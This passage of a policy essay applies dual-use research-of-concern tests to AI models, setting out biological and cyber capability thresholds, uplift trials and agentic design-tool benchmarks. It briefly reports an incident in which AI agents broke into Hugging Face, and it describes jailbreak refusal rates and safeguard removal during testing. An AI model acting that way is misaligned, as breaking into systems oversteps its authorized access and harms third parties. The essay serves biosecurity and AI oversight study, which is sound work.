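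The joint committee has begun to pay more attention to AI. The DFG press release *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* names generative AI alongside work on pathogens as research that others could misuse. Leopoldina's page *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* lists a specialist in machine learning theory among the members, and Leopoldina reports that the committee's mandate now runs until 2030. The local committees may find AI cases harder to judge, since many have had little practice and, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, often have no way to preserve what they learn from one case to the next.

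## Applying the test of concern to a model, element by element

A reviewer could apply the US definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) as it stands to an AI model by using it without a list of microbes or outcomes, as the German committees use theirs. The US government's 2024 wording has three elements: foreseeability ("reasonably anticipated"), directness ("no, or only minor, modification") and magnitude ("significant threat"). Reviewers weighed the benefits later, when deciding whether and how the work should go ahead.

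The current policy, in the text ASPR hosts, keeps the foreseeability test but has no equivalent of the phrase about modification. The 2024 definition is therefore the better one to analyze.

### Four cases

The best-known example of a misdirected model is the toxic-molecule demonstration that Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published in 2022. Their drug-discovery model normally avoided toxicity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that after the team reversed this goal, the model listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours, some known and some new. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the team's paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Ekins told the National Academies workshop on computational biology that the article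 had gone online unintentionally and was open to everyone for a month. He would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

EpiCast, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates the spread of respiratory disease. Its simulated people follow simple rules, and the course of an epidemic emerges from their contacts. Officials used simulations like it to make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos told the workshop that someone could also misuse them, especially because most journals require authors to release their code.

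The other two cases are more general. One is a protein-design tool such as RFdiffusion, which anyone can download. The other is a chatbot that a company hosts and has trained to refuse dangerous requests.

### Foreseeability

It would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee the misuse of a chatbot. Suppose it has 100 million users, and one person in ten million would try to use it in a serious attack. The probability that at least one of them tries is

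1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

But a search engine with as many users would get the same result, so this reading of "reasonably anticipated" excludes almost nothing. The 2024 definition avoids the problem because reviewers had to anticipate what the work would provide, not whether somebody would misuse it. Reviewers of an experiment might consider whether a virus was likely to become more transmissible, while reviewers of a model would have to consider whether it was likely to have a dangerous ability.

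Experts can often anticipate a narrow model's capabilities in advance. A team that trains a model to predict antibody escape, for example, knows what it will do if the project succeeds. The developers of a general model may have to train it first and then test it to find out. The 2024 policy allowed for this by calling for evaluation throughout a project, on the grounds that research "can produce unanticipated results". Testing a finished model anticipates its capabilities late, but it can still happen before the public has access.

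It is harder to decide whose expectations count. The policy relied on people with expertise "relevant to the research in question". A plant pathologist has that expertise for a tulip fungus, but a chatbot could require virologists, chemists, computer security specialists and people who know how language models behave. No committee of five could cover all of those fields. Ekins's experience also showed that expertise in the model alone is not enough.

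Expectations can also go out of date. Feilim Mac Gabhann told the National Academies workshop that information that seemed harmless on release can become risky because of later developments. An experiment's reviewers can reassess it each year and change the plan, but reassessing a model comes too late if the developer has already released the weights.

A participant in the National Academies workshop disagreed with people who conclude that prediction is hopeless. If experts put the chance of a very dangerous outcome at 50 percent, the participant said, the researchers should stop without testing the idea in a laboratory. Stopping seems right in extreme cases, but most models are not extreme. The test of concern can be applied to a general model only if developers can replace much of the prediction with testing.

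### Directness and fine-tuning

The 2012 policy used the phrase "directly misapplied," which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* quotes. The 2024 wording is looser, but it does not specify how much further work counts as minor.

For AI models, the main dispute is likely to be over fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, the DNA model trained without human viruses, on data from 110 such viruses. The fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

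One can make a good case that this was a minor modification. The researchers reused nearly everything the original developers had paid for and added comparatively little data. An attacker who did the same would not need to know how to build a model. If the law treated every fine-tuned model as a new product, developers could escape responsibility by leaving the last step to someone else.

But if fine-tuning always counts as a minor change, any released model needs only a minor change to do whatever people can train it to do. A model that writes poetry would count as directly misusable because someone could train it on virology papers, and the kitchen-knife objection would apply again.

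A reviewer could judge whether a modification is minor by comparing the effort it takes with the effort of getting the same ability without the model. A week of fine-tuning would be minor if it replaced two years of work. By this measure, removing a chatbot's refusals is usually a minor change, because the model already has the ability. Adding an ability that depends on scarce data is a larger change, since much of the danger comes from the data. The modification in the Evo 2 study falls between these two cases.

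In the 2022 demonstration, the team hardly had to change the model, but the molecules it designed were untested. A reviewer could therefore find that the model met the directness test but the molecules did not. The 2024 definition covered both "information" and "technologies", so a committee would need to record which one it was judging.

### Magnitude and the baseline

The biological rules have a built-in baseline. Most of their listed outcomes are comparisons, such as increasing transmissibility or enhancing susceptibility, and reviewers compare the altered microbe with the unaltered one. A model has no similar baseline. Reviewers could compare its users with people who have only a library, people who have the internet, or people who have last year's models.

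The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the test of concern. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected to the alarm over the drug-discovery demonstration partly because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. Compared with existing weapons, a list of new ones adds little for an attacker who could make an old one, but it adds more if the baseline is a chemist with no such list.

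Comparing a model with what is already available has an obvious advantage, since restricting a model that gives attackers nothing new would cost its users something and protect nobody. The weakness is that the baseline moves. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10 percent more capable than the last, and reviewers consider 10 percent insignificant. After ten releases, the attacker is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

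times as capable, although no single release posed a significant threat. Reviewers could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed point, such as the tools available in a particular year. They would then have to decide what to do when a model fails the fixed comparison but adds nothing to its competitors.

The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for different groups of users. People acting alone may gain information but still lack laboratory skills. A state already has specialists, so it gains less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more. Measured effects also differ by task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet.

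### Access and the ceiling of harm

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), written when GPT-4 was among the strongest language models, the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two kinds of magnitude. He argued that language models mainly widen access to existing knowledge and skills, while biological design tools, which generate new proteins or other biological agents, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that the most capable people could do.

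A simplified formula shows the difference. For a group of people with similar skills,

expected harm = number who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success.

In Sandbrink's account, a language model raises the chance of success for many groups. It may also raise the number who try, by making biological weapons seem easier to build. A design tool raises the harm that a skilled group could cause. These factors multiply, so doubling the chance of success and tripling the harm would make the total six times as large.

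Sandbrink supported the first part with the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed, although a trained virologist led the work. Sandbrink thought a language model might have filled some of the gaps in the group's knowledge. He left open whether written instructions could replace tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice.

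He recommended different precautions for language models and design tools. For language models, he favored hosted access and outside tests before release, because a few companies built the strongest models and the people who would gain most from them were less able to get around restrictions. Restrictions on design tools would do less to stop skilled attackers, who might have legitimate access or know how to get it. For these tools he put more weight on screening DNA orders, on intelligence work and on norms against biological weapons, though he also suggested restricting access to the riskiest tools.

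This distinction explains why a chatbot and a protein-design tool can both pose a significant threat, but for different reasons. It also helps in assessing the 2022 demonstration. Sandbrink considered AI-designed chemical weapons less alarming than biological ones because chemicals do not spread from person to person, which limits the harm even a new chemical could do.

### When language models run the design tools

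Sandbrink expected the distinction to blur as people combined the two kinds of model, which they have since done. An AI agent can now choose a design tool, run it, read the results and try again. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the contribution of language models alone as debatable and the risks of combining them with design tools as clearer.

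Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, measured how well agents could use protein-design tools. They split a dual-use design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, all on a computer, and tried 15 language models. Seven refused everything. The others varied widely, and the two best matched or beat most of the human specialists' average scores:

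| Task | 11 human specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Doing the whole project was much harder. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate the chance of a perfect run, which for Gemini gives

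1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about one in 37. This probably understates what a person working with the model could do, since that person could repeat a failed step. On the other hand, the testers supplied correct results from earlier steps, and nobody made the proteins. Companies have also released stronger language models since.

A newer benchmark, *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), compared language models working alone with the same models using design tools over several rounds. With the tools, the average biosecurity risk score rose by about a third, from 0.359 to 0.475. Claude Fable 5 gained the most, at 0.47. Models that started with low scores tended to gain more, as if the tools limited how high any model could score. The gains were much smaller when the tools did not measure the property the model was trying to improve.

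These results support part of Sandbrink's argument. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, the design tools still seem to set the ceiling, while the language model makes it easier to reach. But wide access and a high ceiling can no longer be treated as problems with separate products and separate users, because a beginner who could not operate a design tool in 2023 may now be able to have an agent operate it.

The combination also complicates the directness test. Chan and colleagues note that the software around an agent can make it more capable than the language model alone, and can provide help that the model alone would refuse to give. A committee that tested a chatbot and a design tool separately might clear both and miss what they can do together. However, Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it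 worked.

### Weighing benefits across millions of users

A committee can usually name the main benefit of an experiment, such as better surveillance of a virus. A chatbot has many small benefits, which can still be added up, as governments routinely do with small time savings when they plan roads. The difficulty is in determining the risks to weigh against them.

Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a year to each of 100 million people, or $5 billion in total, and the danger is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the danger only if the chatbot adds less than

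5 billion ÷ 10 trillion = 1/2,000

to the annual chance of such a pandemic. One expert might estimate the added chance at one in 500 and another at one in 20,000. They would reach opposite verdicts, and nobody has the data to settle the matter.

Reviewers can make the problem easier by weighing a safeguard rather than the whole model. Most people who use a chatbot to write letters or fix code would lose nothing if it refused to coach them through a dangerous experiment, so reviewers can leave those users' billions of dollars in benefits out of the comparison. They then need to weigh only the reduction in risk against the burden on scientists who have a good reason to ask. Sandbrink similarly argues that restricting an ability may be justified if it lowers the risk considerably and places little burden on legitimate users.

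This works less well for specialized models, whose useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale had removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. The model kept most of its usefulness but became worse at tasks that matter to vaccine developers, such as predicting viral fitness. Even here, the company's decision was more manageable than weighing all protein research against all possible misuse would have been.

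The current US policy's footnote on benefits would be a poor guide to such decisions because it would give a vaccine model credit for its purpose but give none to a chatbot that taught a million children to read.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. The 2026 policy requires investigators to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks alongside biological ones, but it does not define "information hazard".

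The idea covers a case that the DURC elements can miss, in which people may learn something harmful from a text with no technical detail. According to Sandbrink, al-Qaeda made serious efforts to get anthrax only after the US government commented publicly on the risk of bioterrorism. The comments described no experiment and gave no method, but they suggested that an attack might succeed.

Language models make this problem worse because they can gather scattered facts and point to research that someone could misuse. The combined answer might fail a review that each source would pass on its own. Chan and colleagues mention an early classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. A reviewer who looked only at the training documents would have struggled to spot this risk.

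The concept also applies to research on the danger itself. Cai and colleagues did not disclose which virus they had used, which properties the agents had to change or how the scoring worked. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans described the review of a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening. The reviewers' opinions depended heavily on how much risk they tolerated, and the most cautious could have the most influence, because details might be removed until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and more formal norms for deciding which information hazards are significant.

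The concept is too broad, though, to serve as a classification by itself. A map or a chemistry textbook could help an attacker, so reviewers still need to test for directness and magnitude. The concept also fits some AI systems badly. If an agent designs a protein and orders the DNA, its user may learn nothing, and the danger comes from what the agent has done.

### Verdicts

| | Drug-discovery model | Epidemic simulation | Protein-design tool | General chatbot |
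|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Yes, for people trained to look | Yes, in outline | Yes for simple functions, less so for complex ones | Misuse is certain; abilities need testing |
| Directness | High for the model, lower for the molecules | Low: it supplies no pathogen | Uncertain: the user needs a laboratory and either skill or an agent | High if it answers; otherwise depends on access to the weights |
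| Magnitude | Serious, but chemicals do not spread like a disease | Small by itself | Could raise the ceiling | Could widen access |
| Benefits | New drugs | Planning for outbreaks | Vaccines and antibodies | Very large, mostly unrelated to the danger |
| Information hazard | The list of molecules | Results showing where defenses fail | Particular designs | Answers that combine scattered facts |
| Verdict | List of concern; model borderline | Usually not of concern | Depends on what it can design | Not as a whole, but some abilities may be |

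In the drug-discovery case, the list of molecules and the model need separate verdicts. The list has little use except as a warning, and a general description can serve that purpose. The model is harder to judge because its good toxicity estimates make it useful but also made the demonstration possible. Someone who accepts von Csefalvay's baseline might clear the model altogether. A company could reasonably keep such a model private and continue to use it.

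For the epidemic simulation, Del Valle suggested asking whether the research enables harmful capabilities, whether people without special knowledge could exploit or enhance the model, and whether it could inform or inspire an attacker. EpiCast might raise the last concern if someone published detailed results about a failed response to an outbreak. That would be a reason to review those results, much as the journal's editors reviewed the 2005 paper on the milk supply, but it would hardly justify restricting a program that helps health agencies prepare.

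The verdict on protein-design tools is the least stable. Alex John London, who co-chaired the workshop, thought that most computational biology probably raised little concern and that only a small part was clearly DURC. A tool for stabilizing industrial enzymes would almost certainly raise little concern, but one that could reliably enhance several dangerous properties of a virus would raise concern even if its developers wanted to make vaccines.

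The chatbot may need a second assessment if it can operate the protein-design tool. Its developer would then have to test it with that tool and with tools that other people have built. A company that hosts the chatbot can repeat these tests as new tools appear and block dangerous combinations on its own service. If the company has released the weights, someone else may connect a new tool to the chatbot before the company has tested the combination.

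## Classifying a model by its capabilities

Reviewers can assess whether a general chatbot is able to do particular dangerous things, even if they cannot sensibly classify it as a whole. The largest AI developers and some government testers now do this. They list dangerous capabilities instead of microbes or experiments, test new models for those capabilities, and add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

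### What testers should look for

Early testers of language models mostly asked whether a chatbot could help someone plan a biological attack. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) objected that this question is ambiguous and too narrow. It omits accidents, and testers cannot put it to a model that reads DNA sequences and does not answer questions. They wanted testers to assess whether a model makes large-scale harm to the public meaningfully more likely, whatever its users intend.

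They argued that biologists had already worked out much of what to look for. For two decades, scientists and officials had studied which experiments could lead to serious outbreaks. A biological AI model is designed to do some of what those experiments do, but on a computer, faster and more cheaply. Models should therefore be tested for the ability to help produce the same outcomes that make an experiment worth reviewing.

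They advised against building the tests around lists of pathogens, because biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another and a model might help design something that isn't on any list. The seven outcomes in the older US DURC policies avoid this problem because they describe changes that could happen to many microbes. Pannu and colleagues gave examples of AI capabilities for each outcome, and the table lists them in a shorter, more general form.

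| DURC outcome | Corresponding AI capability |
|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Designing traits that affect virulence |
| Disrupted immunity | Designing viral variants that escape existing immunity |
| Resistance, or evasion of detection | Designing genes for drug resistance, or sequences that DNA screening misses |
| Greater stability or spread | Predicting or designing how well a pathogen survives and spreads |
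| Changed host range | Designing changes in which hosts a pathogen infects |
| More susceptible population | Designing agents that affect particular groups of people |
| Extinct agent revived | Guiding or automating laboratory protocols |

This translation works better than Grinbaum and Adomaitis's attempt to rewrite the same outcomes for language models because the subject is still biology, so host range means the same thing in both columns. A tester could also use most rows to tell two models apart, which was hard to do with general risks such as disinformation.

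Some of the examples fit less well. Under greater spread, the 2024 paper includes models that forecast an epidemic from a pathogen's genome, which health agencies would want during an outbreak. It also lists high-throughput laboratory methods for producing training data, which are not model capabilities. The last row describes help with laboratory work, so it applies mainly to chatbots and agents, while the other rows mostly apply to specialized design models.

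### Pandemics first

Testing a model for every possible contribution to a biological accident or crime would be an "infeasibly large" task and would hold back too much science, according to a 2024 paper by Pannu and colleagues. They wanted testers to start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people or a comparable event in animals, plants or the environment. Toxins and germs that do not spread can kill many people, but the harm eventually stops on its own, while an outbreak may be impossible to stop once it begins.

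Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published a revised version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, in PLOS Computational Biology in 2025. They took their categories from the US government's 2024 policy. They thought every capability on their list should be tested, but gave priority to those matching Category 2, which covered pathogens with pandemic potential. They did not rank the capabilities within that group. The earlier paper had suggested judging each capability by how likely it was to lead to a catastrophe in combination with others, which would give a finer ranking but be much harder to agree on.

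The July 2026 policy has no Category 2, so anyone who now uses this ranking has to defend it on its merits. The argument about spread still seems logically sound to me, but testers who follow it will focus on the abilities that biological models are least likely to have.

Of the example capabilities in the 2025 paper, researchers had fully realized and validated only one, generating viral variants that evade immunity. Pannu and colleagues write that a finding that nearly all biological models lack the others would itself be very informative.

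They also wanted developers to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond to it. The options include leaving dangerous data out of training, removing knowledge from the trained model, limiting who can use the model, and asking a government to weigh the model's risks and benefits. They urged developers to "use a scalpel rather than an ax", so that most models could proceed without much delay.

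The 2024 paper surveyed 12 AI companies and groups and found that, as of March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed biological testing methods and thresholds. Microsoft said it had thresholds but did not disclose them. Google DeepMind said experts had assessed its model's answers to 50 hostile questions in each of three fields, including biology. Six of the 12 had published nothing on the subject.

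Testing of specialized models was further behind. No academic developer of a biological model had shared a testing method by then, and a year later the 2025 paper reported no known published outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had signed a voluntary commitment to test their models before release, but it did not define which capabilities were dangerous.

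### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For this threshold, the policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, perhaps hundreds of suitable experts worldwide, and consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

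OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

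| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces scarce experts for a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, among other routes (2023 wording) |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale; Critical: attacks hardened targets in new ways without human help, among other routes |
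| Comparison | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | For High in biology and chemistry, the tools of 2021 |

Both companies measure some abilities against a fixed year, so small improvements add up instead of escaping notice. But comparing against 2021 gets harder over time, because a volunteer who uses an ordinary search engine today may get an answer written by AI.

The wording also differs between versions of OpenAI's framework. Pannu and colleagues quote the 2023 edition, in which a model was Critical if it gave improved help that enabled "anyone" to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. In the 2025 edition, a model is High if it can help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats. The two groups differ slightly, but OpenAI seems to have moved part of its top category down a level.

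According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk that the company tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Plausibility and severity resemble the foreseeability and magnitude tests for DURC, and "net new" adds a baseline, which those tests lack. Measurability has no counterpart in the biological policies. A company that intends to act on test results needs this criterion in practice, but a serious danger could go untracked because nobody has found a good way to test for it.

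Google DeepMind has also adopted thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, for biological and cyber misuse among other risks.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders.

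For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights from theft. For the higher threshold, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make even well-funded attackers unlikely to succeed, but says it cannot commit to meeting all its industry-wide recommendations alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

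Neither company relies on a single score, though Anthropic once came close. Its early policy called for discussion with experts if people below expert level who used the model were more than 25 percent more accurate on a set of weapons questions than people using Google alone. The rule was ambiguous because 25 percent could mean a relative increase or percentage points. If the Google group got 40 percent right, the threshold could be 50 percent or 65 percent.

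In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. This is nearly the opposite of what Pannu and colleagues had recommended earlier that year, and the disagreement resembles the one in biology over whether to classify research by lists or by consequences. Outsiders can use a fixed score to check whether a company has kept its word. A company that makes an argument instead can allow for a test that has become too easy, but it also has more room to persuade itself that its model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and favors having third parties judge such arguments.

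A list of capabilities, like a list of pathogens, can have gaps. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, yet ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of cyber risks. The policy allows such restrictions but does not require them.

### Levels borrowed from the laboratory

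In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic took the idea of AI Safety Levels from laboratory biosafety levels. Both systems require stronger precautions for greater hazards, and the precautions are supposed to be in place before the dangerous work begins.

In Anthropic's policy, an AI Safety Level could at first describe either a model or its safeguards. The 2024 revision reserved the term for safeguards and used capability thresholds to describe what a model can do. Biologists make much the same distinction, with risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories. The distinction is useful because the right precautions depend on the work as well as on the hazard. Anthropic, for instance, began to allow different safeguards for use by its own staff and by the public.

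The company has since stopped listing the controls that future models will need, an approach it found "overly rigid". It still uses the levels, such as "ASL-3", to describe its present protections.

The analogy between developing AI models and researching microbes was always loose, because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it has ordered and tries to contain it, while a developer may not know what its model can do until after training and then wants millions of people to use it.

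### Evidence of uplift in biology

Both companies' lower biological thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with other tools. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which two groups attempt the same task but only one gets the model.

The 2024 paper discusses two small early studies, one from OpenAI and one from RAND. Participants played attackers planning to use a pathogen, some with leading language models from 2023 and some with only ordinary internet access. The models did not produce a statistically significant improvement in either study. But in OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures of planning, and Pannu and colleagues took this as a hint that later models might help.

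This is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference and the five measures were independent, all five would still favor it one time in 32. The measures were probably not independent, because the same people produced all five scores, and a few unusually able participants in one group could have raised all of that group's scores. The results also did not show that the models were harmless, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

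Later models have done better on some tasks. The 2026 study found that novices were about four times as accurate with language models as without them, but it used only computer-based problems. Neither that study nor the two early ones measured whether participants could do the laboratory work. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plans well still needs equipment, time and practical skill. The thresholds concern people who succeed in making a weapon, so evidence about plans and answers supports a judgement about uplift but is not enough to settle it.

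### OpenAI's first Critical rating

Cybersecurity capabilities are easier to test because evaluators can build a network and let a model attack it without endangering anyone. These tests have been the most demanding trial of the developers' thresholds so far.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

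OpenAI based its decision on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's testing environments and began to monitor all of its agentic uses. Uncertainty was enough for the company to act without a definitive test, much as a "non-trivial likelihood" is enough to bring an experiment under review in US biological policy.

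*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence on December 1. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which the models had to gain administrative control of the most protected part of a simulated company network. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

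| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would do that less than one time in 20, but GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail in some future runs.

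According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's much easier network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Since specialists in testing these models misjudged the next eight months of progress so badly, a university committee probably could not anticipate a model's abilities before training.

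ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the institute sees the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are mainly relevant to the second part of the definition, since the models received only a goal and developed new techniques to reach it. But a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, so the runs did not quite cover an attack from start to finish. The network also had no security staff to respond, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. The first part of the definition, which concerns many real systems, needs different evidence.

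The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, drew a similarly limited conclusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

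The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards because a threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of what the public can get from it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, so the company also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

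### Proxy tasks

Tests of biological capabilities are less realistic than tests on a simulated network, because testers cannot safely make a dangerous design to see whether it works. The 2025 paper notes that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones. The developers of Evo 2, for example, adapted a general benchmark for predicting the effects of changes in proteins.

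A proxy can mislead in either direction. A model may do well on harmless proteins because data about them are plentiful, but fail on a little-studied virus. It may also do badly on the proxy but have a dangerous ability that the proxy does not test. Pannu and colleagues accept that finding good proxies is an unsolved problem. They still prefer standard computer tasks to expert impressions, because other people can repeat the tasks and compare results.

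A partial answer is to treat failures and successes on proxy tasks differently. If a model fails even the easy version of a task, and the testers have tried hard to get it to succeed, it probably cannot do the difficult version. If it succeeds, the developer has a reason to add safeguards or test further, but the result does not show that the model could help make a weapon. This approach worked well while models were weak, but it becomes less useful as they pass all the easy tests. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that ruling out a different threshold, for automating AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

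### Weak prompting

A model may fail a test because evaluators did not bring out its full capabilities. Bringing them out is called elicitation, and it can include giving the model better instructions or tools, letting it reason at length, or sampling many answers and keeping the best. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and a user can recognize a correct answer, the user has about a 65 percent chance of finding one within ten attempts.

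In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, as recorded in the public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps. Its revised policy requires testers to match the effort they would expect from an attacker. This standard is sensible, but testers have to guess how hard an attacker would try.

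The length of a test can also change its result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on the institute's network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the testers had stopped every run after five hours, they would have recorded 12 failures and might have concluded that the model was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute responds by presenting its scores as a minimum, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve them. This is the right way to read a success, but it makes failures hard to use as evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold needs some idea of its maximum score, and no test can rule out that an untried technique would raise it.

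### Changes after the test

A model can also cross a threshold after it has passed its tests, because its developer may improve it or users may connect it to new tools. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on the easier network in six of ten attempts in the institute's tests, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. But the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

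Developers respond by retesting their models. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

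A model can also be dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes the company made after a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported in August that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

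None of this helps much once a model's weights are public. The 2024 paper describes a genome model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Within a few weeks of its release, other scientists had fine-tuned it on such viruses. Testing an open model before release therefore has to include the fine-tuning that outsiders could realistically do.

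## Legal categories for AI models: compute thresholds and government tests

Developers can change their own capability thresholds at any time. Governments also classify AI models, either by the amount of computing used in training or by performance on an official test. The United States adopted a computing threshold in 2023 and turned to testing in 2026, while the European Union relies mainly on the amount of computing.

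### The definition in Executive Order 14110

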